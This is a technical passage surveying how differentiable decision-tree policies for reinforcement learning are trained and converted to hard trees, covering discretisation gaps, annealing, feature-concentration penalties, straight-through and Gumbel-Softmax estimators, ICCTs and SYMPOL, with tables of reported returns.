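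In deeper trees, the hard path can also miss the leaf with the most weight. Suppose the root gives 0.6 to its true branch and 0.4 to its false branch. The next test on the true branch gives 0.55 to one of its leaves, and the next test on the false branch gives 0.95 to one of its leaves. The hard tree takes the heavier branch at each test, so it reaches a leaf with a weight of 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. The heaviest leaf is on the false branch, with a weight of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.

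Blending matters even more when the actions are continuous, such as the force on a cart. The leaves then hold numbers, and the soft tree outputs their weighted average. With leaves of −2 and +2, the output is

−2(1 − μ) + 2μ = 4μ − 2.

This force is 0 at the threshold and changes smoothly around it. With k = 10, the force is 0.92 for a state 0.1 above the threshold and 1.97 for a state 0.5 above it. The soft tree corrects small deviations gently and large ones strongly, although it has only two leaves. The hard tree can only push with full force one way or the other. It would need many more leaves to imitate the gentle corrections, and the conversion does not add any.

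### How small errors add up over an episode

To relate these errors to the return, let V(s) be the soft policy's expected return from state s. Let Q(s, a) be its expected return if it takes action a first and then continues as usual. The advantage of a is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The difference in return between the hard policy and the soft policy is then

J(hard) − J(soft) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γ A(s₁, a₁) + γ² A(s₂, a₂) + … ],

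where the hard policy chooses the actions and therefore also determines which states come up. This is the performance-difference identity, and it holds for any two policies.

It follows from the definitions. The advantage at step t is the expected value of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward. Discounting these terms and adding them up cancels the value of each later state, which appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the total discounted reward minus V(s₀). Averaged over episodes of the hard policy, the total discounted reward is J(hard) and V(s₀) is J(soft).

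The four-cell grid shows how a small loss per step can become a total failure. With a threshold of 0.4 and k = 10, the soft tree has an expected return of about 96 from the bottom-left cell. Moving down there wastes one step, so its advantage is only −0.96. But the hard tree moves down at every step, and with γ = 0.99 its losses add up to 0.96 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 96, the whole return. In general, an average loss of c per step reduces the discounted return by c/(1 − γ), which is 100c here.

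In cart pole, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step until the pole falls or 500 steps have passed, so a single mistake that makes the pole fall loses all the reward that would have followed. Suppose the hard tree makes such a mistake with the same probability at every step. A probability of 0.01 per cent lowers the average return from 500 to 488, 0.1 per cent to 394, and 1 per cent to 99. A hard tree can therefore agree with the soft tree in 99 per cent of states and still lose most of the return.

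The identity also helps compare the sources of error. Hardening a test mainly affects states near its threshold, where the soft tree was already mixing actions. If those actions are about equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm. Dropping a feature can reverse a test even where the soft tree gave one branch nearly all the weight. For example, at the point (0, 1), the test 2x + 1.5y > 1 with k = 10 gives its true branch a weight of 0.993, but the converted test x > 0.5 takes the false branch. Such a reversal can also lead the agent into states it seldom visited while the soft tree was being trained, where the leaves may hold poor actions.

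### Measured gaps with discrete actions

Silva and colleagues converted the best soft tree and the best relaxed rule list for each of their four tasks.

| Task | Soft tree | Hard tree | Relaxed rule list | Hard rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 ± 0 | 499.5 ± 0.8 | 500 ± 0 | 414.4 ± 63.9 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 ± 10.5 | −88 ± 20.4 | 84.5 ± 13.6 | −78.4 ± 32.2 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 ± 3.8 | −36.4 ± 2.6 | −32.3 ± 4.8 | −39.8 ± 1.8 |
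| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 ± 1.1 | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 11.3 ± 1.4 | 0.7 ± 1.3 |

The loss in return from conversion is negligible for the cart-pole tree and modest for wildfire tracking. On lunar lander, conversion turns a positive return into a clearly negative one. Before conversion, the StarCraft rule list had the highest return of any model on that task, but it lost nearly all of that return afterward, so a high soft return does not predict a good hard policy.

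Silva and colleagues describe their converted trees as competitive with the best neural network, which holds on cart pole and wildfire tracking but not on lunar lander. The network scores 87.7 on lunar lander and −86.7 on wildfire tracking, where the hard tree does much better. The converted trees beat ordinary decision trees fitted to the best model's decisions on all four tasks. Those ordinary trees score only 66.3 on cart pole and −280.9 on lunar lander.

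The wildfire tree may have survived conversion because the task suits tests on single features. Each drone observes how far north and west of it each fire lies, and which fire is closer. The fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest. The hard tree compares the north and west distances with thresholds and moves only north or west.

Marton and colleagues found larger gaps. They trained soft trees with PPO on five control tasks and five small grid worlds, with five training runs per task and five test episodes per run. The table gives the averages over each task's 25 episodes.

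| Task | Soft tree | Hard tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 128 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) | −77 | −205 |
| Lunar lander | −124 | −221 |
| Mountain car, continuous | −4 | −10 |
| Pendulum, continuous | −310 | −1343 |
| Grid, random start | 0.966 | 0.662 |
| Grid with a door and key | 0.959 | 0.654 |
| Grid with lava, size 5 | 0.839 | 0.262 |
| Grid with lava, size 7 | 0.953 | 0.381 |
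| Grid with lava in a fixed place | 0.954 | 0.932 |

Converting the soft trees to hard ones lowered every average score. With A2C, a simpler actor-critic algorithm, scores fell more on cart pole, acrobot and lunar lander and less on the other two control tasks. The soft cart-pole trees still scored 500, but the hard ones scored only 11.

Marton and colleagues summarise the control results with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the results. A value above 0.8 conventionally counts as large, and the average over the five tasks was 3.1. The values varied widely, with 0.7 for mountain car, 4.1 for cart pole and 7.6 for the pendulum. Testing the soft trees in new episodes without converting them gave an average of 0.04, so chance differences between episodes explain almost none of the loss.

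Cohen's d measures how clearly the returns differ, not how much useful performance the tree lost. On mountain car, the value of 0.7 comes from a 6-point drop between two policies that both fail. A neural network scores 95 on that task.

Pruning also left the converted trees surprisingly small. A cart-pole tree of depth 7 has 255 nodes, counting tests and leaves. An average of 14 remained after Marton and colleagues removed the tests whose outcome was already fixed by an earlier test or by the range of the feature. Most of the converted tests therefore had no effect, even though the soft versions had all contributed to the output. On mountain car, an average of three nodes remained, enough for one test and two leaves.

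### Why the two cart-pole results differ

Conversion lowered the score of Silva and colleagues' cart-pole tree by half a point and that of Marton and colleagues' trees by 372 points. One reason for the difference may be that Silva and colleagues converted only their best agents, while Marton and colleagues averaged over all five runs of one configuration. If only some soft trees convert badly, an average will include them, but a selection of the best agents may not.

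The two groups also converted different models. Silva and colleagues report that their best cart-pole trees had two leaves. The converted tree in their appendix must be larger, since two of its tests are redundant, but it is still far smaller than a tree with 128 leaves. A smaller tree has fewer tests that the conversion can spoil and fewer leaves to blend. Marton and colleagues also replaced the sigmoid with a related function that can reach exactly 0 and 1, and changed how the tests weight their features, intending both changes as improvements.

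Steepness probably matters too. Silva and colleagues trained it along with the other parameters. Marton and colleagues chose a fixed temperature for each task by searching for the soft tree with the best reward, without considering how well it would convert. They searched temperatures from 0.01 to 1 and selected 1, the softest setting, for eight of the ten tasks, including cart pole. Such a search favors trees that rely on blending, which the conversion removes. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

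### Measured gaps with continuous actions

Paleja and colleagues measured the gap on six tasks with continuous actions, four of which involve driving. Each leaf holds a constant action in some of their trees and a linear formula that computes the action from the state in others. The conversion makes each test hard and limits it to one feature, but leaves the linear formulas unchanged.

| Task | Constant leaves, soft | Constant leaves, hard | Linear leaves, soft | Linear leaves, hard |
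|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1000 | 5 | 1000 | 84 |
| Lunar lander | 226 | −452 | 289 | −127 |
| Lane keeping | 465 | −43,526 | 470 | −39,826 |
| Ring road, one lane | 121 | 68 | 120 | 98 |
| Ring road, several lanes | 1248 | 665 | 1244 | 640 |
| Figure-eight road | 1033 | 323 | 1011 | 246 |

The inverted pendulum is a version of cart pole with adjustable force. The soft tree with constant leaves solves it with one test and two leaves by blending two forces, as in the example above. After conversion, the tree can apply only those two forces and tests only one of the four features, and the pole falls almost at once. Hard trees with constant leaves can do well on this task, but they need to be larger. Paleja and colleagues trained such trees directly and reached a return of 984 with 32 leaves.

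Linear leaves can produce gentle corrections without any blending, and they help on the inverted pendulum, lunar lander and the one-lane ring road. Large losses remain on most tasks, though, so much of the loss must come from converting the tests. On the one-lane ring road, for example, each soft test weighs 44 features, the positions and speeds of 22 vehicles, and the hard test keeps only one of them.

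### Raising the steepness during training

The errors from hard routing shrink if the soft tree is already almost hard when training ends. Because very steep tests give noisy gradients, *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* starts with gentle tests and lowers their temperature T, the inverse of steepness, on a schedule:

T(s) = T₀ (T_min / T₀)^(s/S).

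Here s is the current stage of training and S is the total number of stages. To go from a temperature of 1 to 0.01 in 100 stages, training multiplies the temperature by 0.955 at each stage. This procedure, called annealing, gives the leaves and thresholds time to adapt as the blending disappears, so the tree does not change suddenly at the end.

After training, the bridge study "freezes" the tree by making every test hard and keeping only the most likely action in each leaf. It keeps all the feature weights, so the result is an oblique tree. This avoids the errors from dropping features, but makes the tests harder to read.

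A classification experiment in the study isolates the effect of temperature. It uses 10,000 artificial points with two features and four classes, and trees with 63 tests and 64 leaves. The table gives accuracy on held-out points before and after freezing.

| Temperature | Soft tree | Frozen tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
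| Lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

At a fixed temperature of 1, freezing the tree lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points, although the tree keeps all its features. A fixed temperature of 0.01 reduces this loss to 1.5 percentage points, but the soft tree itself is much worse because it trains badly. Annealing from 1 to 0.01 gives the best soft tree, and freezing it changes accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, equivalent to one of the 2,000 held-out examples. Starting at 100 lowers accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The study recommends starting at 1 if the features have been scaled.

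These figures are for single decisions. An agent's errors can add up over an episode, so the same rate of disagreement could reduce return much more in a reinforcement-learning task.

The study then applied the method to bridge maintenance with PPO. The state, s₁ to s₄, gives the shares of a bridge's steel girders in each of four conditions, from best to worst. Each year the agent does nothing or chooses maintenance, repair, rehabilitation or replacement. It tries to minimise the discounted cost of this work plus the expected cost of a bridge failure. The soft tree has 11 levels, counting the leaves, and so begins with 1,023 tests.

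To simplify the tree, training adds an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of all feature weights, multiplied by 0.01. Three pruning steps follow after freezing:

- If all the weights in a test are negligible compared with its threshold, the test always gives the same answer, and pruning replaces it with the branch that it always takes.
- If the conditions along a path contradict each other, no state can follow it, and pruning removes it. A linear program checks for such contradictions.
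- If both leaves below a test hold the same action, pruning merges them.

Only one test remained after the conversion. The policy is to repair the bridge if 5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0, and otherwise to carry out maintenance. Over 1,000 simulated episodes its average cost was 1,594, compared with 1,577 for the soft tree and 1,541 for a neural network. The conversion raised the cost by about 1 per cent, which is less than the standard error of either average.

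This is encouraging, but it does not show that annealing closed the gap, because the study included no reinforcement-learning policy trained without annealing. The task also needed only one test, so the conversion could lose little. The penalty needs careful tuning as well, since multiplying the L1 term by 0.1 instead of 0.01 raised the soft tree's cost to 3,754.

The surviving test is nearly a test on one feature. Since the proportions add up to 1, the policy always chooses repair when s₁ is below 0.68 and always chooses maintenance when it is above 0.71, so s₂ matters only between those values. Dropping s₂ with the largest-weight rule would give a threshold of 0.68 and change very few decisions. The study describes the policy partly as a comparison between s₁ and s₂, and suggests that maintenance may be enough when s₁ is larger. This is misleading, because the policy chooses repair when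 s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = 0.2.

The heat-pump study reduces a different mismatch. In an ordinary soft tree, every state helps train every test, including tests it would never reach in a hard tree. The heat-pump method builds its tree one test at a time to imitate a trained neural network, and trains each new test only on the states the earlier tests send to it. The lower tests are therefore suited to the regions they will handle after conversion. The study does not compare returns before and after conversion, so the effect on the gap between them is unknown.

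### Penalties that concentrate each test on one feature

Annealing does not reduce the number of features in a test. If the tree needs axis-aligned tests, it is better to concentrate each test's weights on one feature gradually during training than to discard most of the weights at conversion, because the thresholds and the other tests can then adjust to the loss of each feature.

An L1 penalty does this only indirectly, by pushing all weights towards zero, including the useful ones. Smaller weights also make a test less steep, so the penalty works against annealing. A test with a weight of 0.01 at a temperature of 0.01 is only as steep as one with a weight of 1 at a temperature of 1.

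*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* instead penalises the way in which a test divides its weight among the features. As in its effective number of features, ρ_j is the share of feature j in the sum of the absolute weights. For a test with d features, the concentration is

C = Σ_j (ρ_j − 1/d)² / (1 − 1/d).

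The concentration C measures the squared distance from an even division and ranges from 0, when all features have equal shares, to 1, when one feature has the entire share. The penalty is λ(1 − C̄), where C̄ is the average concentration over all tests and λ sets the penalty's strength. Doubling all the weights in a test leaves C unchanged, so the penalty does not make tests less steep.

The gradient of C shows how the penalty works. With Q for the sum of the squared shares and S for the sum of the absolute weights,

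∂C/∂w_j = 2 sign(w_j) (ρ_j − Q) / ((1 − 1/d) S).

The penalty therefore enlarges weights whose share is above Q and shrinks those whose share is below it. In the test 2x + 1.5y > 1, the shares are 0.57 and 0.43 and Q is 0.51, so the penalty increases the weight on x and decreases the weight on y. The larger weight keeps growing unless the task objective counteracts the penalty. If y were measured in units twice as large, its weight would be 3 and the penalty would favor y instead, so proper scaling matters as much for this penalty as for the largest-weight rule.

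The paper first tested the penalty on two classification data sets with five random seeds each. The table compares it with no penalty, an L1 penalty, and an L2 penalty, which uses squared weights.

| Penalty | Wine: effective features (of 13) | Wine: accuracy | Digits: effective features (of 64) | Digits: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.94 | 100.0% | 45.28 | 92.3% |
| L1 | 5.23 | 100.0% | 30.13 | 94.9% |
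| L2 | 8.49 | 100.0% | 43.25 | 96.0% |
| Concentration | 1.54 | 93.9% | 9.06 | 94.6% |

The concentration penalty reduces the number of features far more than the others do. It lowers accuracy by 6 points on the wine data and raises it slightly on the digits data. The tests in the digits tree vary widely in how many features they use. Their average concentration was 0.66, and if every test had that value, the effective number of features would be 1.5. The average is 9, so some tests must still mix many features, and converting those tests to a single feature would probably do the most damage.

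In the reinforcement learning experiments, PPO trained trees of 7 tests for cart pole and 15 for the simplified Pac-Man game. In the runs the paper reports in detail, the concentration penalty raised the average share of the leading feature from 0.47 to 0.82 in cart pole and from 0.18 to 0.82 in Pac-Man. All the Pac-Man policies cleared the map in every evaluation episode, whichever penalty they used. In cart pole, an episode counted as a success if the return was at least 475. The trees with the concentration penalty and those with no penalty always succeeded, while the L1 tree succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes and the L2 tree in 47 per cent. The comparison used one fixed strength for each penalty, so a weaker L2 penalty might have done better.

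A leading share of 0.82 would reduce the conversion's errors but not remove them. If x had 82 per cent of the weight in the two-feature example, with its own weight and the threshold unchanged, the test would be 2x + 0.44y > 1. Converting it to x > 0.5 would change the decision in 11 per cent of states instead of 33 per cent. In a task like cart pole, those changed decisions could still make the pole fall.

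The paper never converts its trees and presents this as an advantage, because the tree a person inspects is the same one that acts. That tree is still soft, however, and the paper leaves to future work how well the trees would perform if each test kept only its leading feature.

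## Hard decisions with substitute gradients: the straight-through estimator

The discretisation gap arises because training optimises a soft tree, but the deployed policy is a hard one. Straight-through methods make every decision with a hard tree from the start of training and use a smooth function only to compute the gradient. Bengio, Léonard and Courville described the technique in 2013 for neural networks with on-off units. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, applied it to trees with continuous actions, and Marton and colleagues later used it to train axis-aligned trees with PPO.

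### How the estimator works

Suppose a test must choose between two branches and gives them the scores q = (3, 0). Paleja and colleagues compute the choice in three lines:

- **soft = softmax(q).** The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives (0.95, 0.05).
- **hard = one_hot(argmax(soft)).** This puts a 1 in the position of the largest entry and a 0 elsewhere, which gives (1, 0).
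- **output = hard + soft − stop_gradient(soft).** The function stop_gradient returns its input unchanged, so the two soft terms cancel and the output is exactly (1, 0).

The soft terms cancel in the value but not in the derivative. Software that computes derivatives treats anything inside stop_gradient as a constant, and the hard term has a derivative of zero, so only the derivative of soft remains. For the first branch, that derivative is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045 per unit of its score.

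For two branches with scores (z, 0), the softmax gives the first branch a probability of σ(z), the same sigmoid as in a soft tree. A straight-through test therefore outputs 0 or 1, but the gradients for its threshold and weights are computed with the derivative of a soft test.

In a tree, the indicator for each leaf is a product of test outputs. Differentiating this product with respect to one test leaves the other factors at their hard values of 0 or 1, so a test that the state does not reach gets no gradient. For a test on the state's path, the gradient depends on how the leaf that the state reached compares with the leaf it would have reached if only that test had gone the other way.

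In the earlier four-leaf example, the three tests had soft values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. With hard tests, the state goes to the first leaf, where the probability of "left" is 0.9. Reversing the root's result would send it to the fourth leaf, where the probability is 0.1, so the root's gradient contains the difference, 0.8. In the soft tree, the same factor was 0.45, because it was the difference between the average probabilities on the two sides. The test on the root's false branch gets no gradient from this state.

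### Why the gradient is biased

An estimator is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true derivative. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) explains that the straight-through estimator is biased because it differentiates a computation other than the one that produced the output. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) formalizes this for a randomly sampled choice, where the estimator replaces the derivative of the sampling step with the identity matrix.

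In the four-cell grid, this bias is useful. The return of the tree "if x ≤ v then right, else down" is constant in v except at two jumps, so an unbiased estimate of its slope at v = 0.4 would be zero. Suppose the test has a steepness of 10 and each leaf picks its less likely action 10 per cent of the time. In the bottom-left cell, the agent occasionally moves right and reaches the goal, which gives that move a positive advantage. The substitute derivative of the test there is 1.97, so the update raises v. Once v passes 0.5, the tree leads to the goal from every cell. If the leaves were deterministic, the agent would never try the other action, so it would have nothing to learn from.

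In the one-step example with a threshold of 0.3 and the same random leaves, the hard policy's slope is 0.8. The straight-through estimate of this slope averages 0.03 for a steepness of 2, 0.57 for 10 and 0.80 for 50. These averages equal the slopes of the corresponding soft policies, because the expected reward is linear in the action probabilities. A steeper substitute reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off for simulations that proceed one reaction at a time, and finds the biased gradients effective in practice.

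Because the average gradients are proportional, a hard tree with one test learns the same threshold as a soft tree. In the earlier example, where A is right between 0.2 and 0.4 and above 0.7, a steepness of 5 gives a threshold of about 0.62. The hard tree is then right in 72 per cent of states, although a threshold of 0.7 would make it right in 80 per cent. Acting with a hard tree removes the conversion step, but the smoothed gradient can still put the threshold in the wrong place.

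*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) concludes that the estimator's bias is low when the function that uses the choice is nearly linear and high otherwise. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) derives the reason, which is that the estimator replaces the actual difference in value between two options with a straight-line prediction from the slope at one of them. Both analyses concern randomly sampled choices, but the estimator makes the same straight-line prediction for the tests in a hard tree.

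This matters for continuous actions. Paleja and colleagues train their trees with soft actor-critic (SAC), which adjusts the policy using the slope of the critic's value with respect to the action. Suppose a test chooses between two leaves with forces of 0 and 1, and the critic's value for a force u is −(u − 0.4)². Force 0 is better, with a value of −0.16 against −0.36. But at u = 0 the slope is +0.8, so the gradient pushes the test towards the worse leaf. At u = 1 the slope is −1.2, and the gradient pushes it back. Training also adjusts the forces in the leaves, and the conflict disappears if one of them reaches 0.4.

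Panda and colleagues found related failures in regression, where the squared error is curved in the same way. They generated 30,000 examples with a random tree of height 5, then gave a second tree the same parameters except for the two weights at its root. When they trained those two weights, the straight-through estimator settled on wrong values, while a method that blends the two highest-scoring leaves during training moved steadily towards the right ones.

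A second experiment showed that straight-through training can leave much of a tree unused. On the CTSlice data set, only 8 of the 32 leaves received more than 180 examples each by the end of training, compared with 20 when training blended the best four leaves. Part of the reason is that only the selected leaf learns from an example. Moving the example to another leaf raises the error at first, because that leaf has not learned to handle it, so training tends to keep the old assignment. When Panda and colleagues kept the blended routing but updated only one leaf per example, 15 leaves received more than 180 examples each.

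The tree in these experiments had a single straight-through step that selected among all the leaves, so even distant leaves influenced every test. Panda and colleagues consider this influence the more harmful of the two problems. When each test has its own straight-through step and the leaf indicators are products, as in GradTree, the only other leaves that have any influence are those the state would reach if one test were reversed. Such trees still update only the leaf that the state reaches.

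### Interpretable continuous control trees

Paleja and colleagues use the estimator in interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs) to choose one feature for each test, one branch for each state and a few features for the formula in each leaf. They illustrate the first two choices with a state x = (2, 3), weights w = (2, 1), a threshold term b = 1 and a steepness of 1.

To choose the feature, the tree applies a softmax to the absolute weights, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. It turns these into (1, 0) and multiplies by the weights, which leaves (2, 0). The test's score is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The sigmoid of 3 is 0.95, which the tree rounds to 1, so the state takes the true branch. A person can read the test as x₁ > 0.5.

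Although the second feature has no effect on this output, its weight still gets a gradient. The derivatives of the test's output are about 0.099 for the first weight, −0.009 for the second and −0.045 for b. The second weight's gradient comes from the softmax, where increasing that weight would shift the choice from x₁, which contributes 4 to the score, towards x₂, which contributes 3. An unused feature can gain weight in this way and eventually replace the one in use.

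This is the same largest-weight rule that Silva and colleagues apply after training, and it is just as sensitive to the units of the features. But in an ICCT, the thresholds and leaves can adapt to the choice of feature throughout training. Paleja and colleagues keep the softmax temperature at 1 because values near zero can give the gradients high variance.

The leaves hold linear formulas, also called controllers. Each leaf has a separate set of weights that ranks the features, and its formula uses only the top e features, with e fixed in advance. With e = 0, each leaf outputs a constant. In one lunar lander tree with e = 1, a leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5. The agent adds random noise to these outputs during training to explore, and uses them without noise at deployment.

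### Returns of ICCTs

Paleja and colleagues compared ICCTs with neural networks and with trees distilled by DAgger, a method that runs the tree and labels the states it visits with the actions a trained network would take. The table gives average returns over five training runs. The last column is for their largest network, which has more than 67,000 parameters.

| Task | Distilled tree | ICCT, constant leaves | ICCT, two features per leaf | ICCT, all features | Largest network |
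|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 776.6 | 984.0 | 1000.0 | 1000.0 | 1000.0 |
| Lunar lander | 184.7 | 192.4 | 258.4 | 300.5 | 298.5 |
| Lane keeping | 395.2 | 374.2 | 458.5 | 476.6 | 478.2 |
| Ring road, one lane | 121.5 | 120.5 | 121.9 | 120.7 | 121.7 |
| Ring road, several lanes | 1249.4 | 1271.7 | 1280.4 | 1248.6 | 1011.9 |
| Figure-eight road | 1113.8 | 1003.8 | 1088.6 | 994.1 | 1104.3 |

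ICCTs performed much better than soft trees converted after training. On lunar lander, the converted tree with constant leaves scored −452. The comparison with distillation was closer, as an ICCT with constant leaves did much better than the distilled tree on the inverted pendulum but worse on lane keeping and the figure-eight road.

Much of the advantage on lunar lander and lane keeping comes from the linear leaves. On lunar lander, letting each leaf use all the features raises the return from 192 to 300, even though the tree shrinks from 32 leaves to 8. On the inverted pendulum, a tree with two leaves and all features is enough, so the policy is a single test that chooses between two linear controllers.

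The abstract reports that ICCTs outperform baselines by up to 33 per cent in driving. This figure comes from the multi-lane ring road and compares the ICCT with the average of three networks, the smallest of which scored only 646. The ICCT leads the best of the three, which scored 1,239.5, by about 3 per cent. But the ICCT with two features per leaf has 205 parameters on this task, while that network has 3,266.

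In a simulation of the I-94 highway in Michigan, policies with similar returns differed greatly in safety. An ICCT with four leaves and two features per leaf had a return of 911 and made no unsafe lane changes in ten episodes. A tree of the same size with one feature per leaf had a return of 859 but made 30. A network with 862 parameters had a return of 901 and made none.

### Adding noise with Gumbel-Softmax

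Gumbel-Softmax is another common way to differentiate through a discrete choice. It adds a random number gⱼ to each score qⱼ and then applies a softmax with temperature τ:

yⱼ = exp((qⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((qᵢ + gᵢ)/τ).

Each gⱼ is a sample from the Gumbel distribution, computed as −log(−log u) with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, the probability that option j has the highest noisy score is exactly its ordinary softmax probability. As τ approaches zero, y approaches a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the formula becomes a random draw from the softmax. Gradients can pass through the formula because the noise does not depend on the parameters. Many implementations also add the straight-through trick, using the hard choice for the output and the smooth formula for the gradient.

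In the ICCT example, a test with Gumbel noise would use the first feature in 73 per cent of decisions and the second in 27 per cent. When the noise is added to the choice of branch, it has the same effect as shifting the threshold at random, because the difference between two Gumbel numbers follows a logistic distribution. A soft test averages over these same shifts.

Paleja and colleagues replaced the softmax in their trees with Gumbel-Softmax and kept all other settings the same. They evaluated the trees both as trained and after conversion to hard trees.

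| Task and leaf type | Straight-through | Gumbel-Softmax, as trained | Gumbel-Softmax, hard tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, all features | 300.5 | 276.7 | 239.0 |
| Lunar lander, two features | 258.4 | 161.7 | 62.3 |
| Lunar lander, one feature | 190.1 | 113.2 | −20.1 |
| Lane keeping, all features | 476.6 | 412.6 | 309.1 |
| Lane keeping, two features | 458.5 | −560.6 | −945.0 |
| Lane keeping, one feature | 437.6 | −853.4 | −658.1 |

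Gumbel noise lowers the return in all six cases, and the discretisation gap reappears in five of them. The return drops most when the leaves can use only one or two features, perhaps because the noise then also changes which features enter each formula. Tuning the settings for Gumbel-Softmax might have narrowed the difference.

Lowering the temperature τ may not remove the bias of the straight-through version. In an analysis for image generation, *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) shows that the bias depends on the mismatch between the hard and smooth outputs, and can persist as τ approaches zero if the choice remains uncertain.

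Marton argues in his thesis that random sampling is a poor fit for decision trees, because a tree needs the best feature for each test and a threshold should send a given state the same way every time. Random changes at one test can also disturb training throughout the tree below it. In his classification experiments, the plain straight-through estimator consistently outperformed Gumbel-Softmax.

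### GradTree and SYMPOL

GradTree, a method for training classification trees, uses the straight-through estimator for both the choice of feature and the choice of branch. SYMPOL, short for symbolic tree-based on-policy reinforcement learning, uses a GradTree as the policy and trains it with PPO. The tree stays hard and axis-aligned throughout training.

GradTree stores the choice of features in a matrix with one row for each test and one column for each feature. It converts each row into probabilities with entmax, a relative of softmax that can output exact zeros, and then into a vector ι with a single 1. A second matrix of the same size holds a threshold for every feature in every test. With τ for a test's row of thresholds, the test computes

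round(σ(ι·s − ι·τ)).

Since ι selects one feature and its threshold, this equals 1 when the feature is above the threshold and 0 when it is below. The backward pass skips the rounding and the conversion of ι to a one-hot vector, but still differentiates through the sigmoid and entmax.

Each test in GradTree stores a separate threshold for each feature because a threshold that suits one feature may not suit another. In cart pole, a useful threshold for the cart's position may be far outside the range of the pole's angle. If a test switches from position to angle, it uses the threshold stored for angle. Only the selected feature's threshold gets a gradient, so the others keep their values until the test selects their features again. Marton describes this as a memory mechanism. Cart pole has 4 features, so a SYMPOL tree of depth 7, which has 127 tests, stores 508 thresholds and uses 127 of them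 at a time.

The formula has no steepness factor, so the scale of the features determines how much the gradient concentrates near the threshold. If the pole's angle is given in radians, it ranges only from about −0.21 to 0.21. The sigmoid's derivative is then almost the same in every state, so states far from the threshold influence the threshold about as much as states close to it. Rescaling the features avoids this.

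SYMPOL's leaves hold action probabilities. For continuous actions, each leaf holds the mean of a normal distribution, and all leaves share one learned standard deviation per action. The agent explores by sampling actions from these distributions, even though its route through the tree is deterministic.

### Why changes near the root destabilise training

A state that crosses a hard threshold enters a different subtree. The two subtrees below the root are the largest, and in a tree of depth 7 each has its own 63 tests and 64 leaves.

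Switching features can be even more disruptive than moving a threshold. If two features have almost equal scores, a tiny update can replace one with the other. If the old and new tests each split the states in half, independently of each other, they disagree on half of all states. The tree then sends those states to tests and leaves that had adapted to different states.

PPO's clipping does not prevent such jumps. In a hard tree, a state switches leaves all at once. If it moves from a leaf that gives an action a probability of 0.1 to one that gives it 0.9, the ratio of the new probability to the old jumps to 9, well past the usual limit of 1.2. The new actions also lead the agent to new states, so the next batch of experience may differ greatly from the last.

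Marton and colleagues use four remedies:

- **Growing rollouts.** The number of environment steps between updates doubles in stages until it reaches 128 times its initial value. Small samples let the agent learn quickly at first, and larger ones later cover the longer and more varied episodes of a better policy.
- **Growing batches.** The number of examples behind each gradient step increases at the same rate, which reduces noise. To save memory, the program adds up the gradients of several small batches before it changes the tree.
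- **Selective weight decay.** Each update slightly shrinks the feature scores and leaf parameters, so that a test does not become too committed to one feature or a leaf to one action. It does not shrink the thresholds, since that would only pull them towards zero.
- **A neural critic.** Only the actor is a tree.

They then removed each remedy in turn. The normalised score in the last column puts the five tasks on a common scale, where higher is better.

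| Version | Cart pole | Acrobot | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Pendulum | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SYMPOL | 500.0 | −79.9 | −57.4 | 94.3 | −323.3 | 0.988 |
| Without weight decay | 416.1 | −78.3 | −97.3 | 0.0 | −393.5 | 0.865 |
| Without growing rollouts | 456.1 | −92.0 | −178.2 | −144.1 | −434.4 | 0.598 |
| Without growing batches | 498.8 | −81.7 | −320.7 | −1818.8 | −434.4 | 0.372 |
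| Without a separate neural critic | 135.6 | −196.4 | −276.8 | −552.4 | −1219.4 | 0.080 |

Replacing the neural critic with a tree hurts performance most. The policy gradient depends on the critic's advantage estimates, so a critic that predicts returns poorly distorts every actor update. Growing batches matter little on cart pole and acrobot but are essential on lunar lander and mountain car. Removing weight decay slightly improves the acrobot score, so weight decay doesn't help on every task. The two identical pendulum scores may be a copying error.

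### Comparison with distilled trees and neural networks

Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with neural networks trained by PPO and with ordinary decision trees distilled from those networks. To distill a network, they recorded 25 episodes of its behavior, about 12,500 state-action pairs, and fitted a tree to them. They ran 60 trials each for SYMPOL and the networks to find good training settings. The scores are again averages over 25 test episodes.

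| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum, continuous | −323 | −1251 | −854 | −191 |
| Grid, random start | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.845 | 0.963 |
| Grid with a door and key | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.963 |
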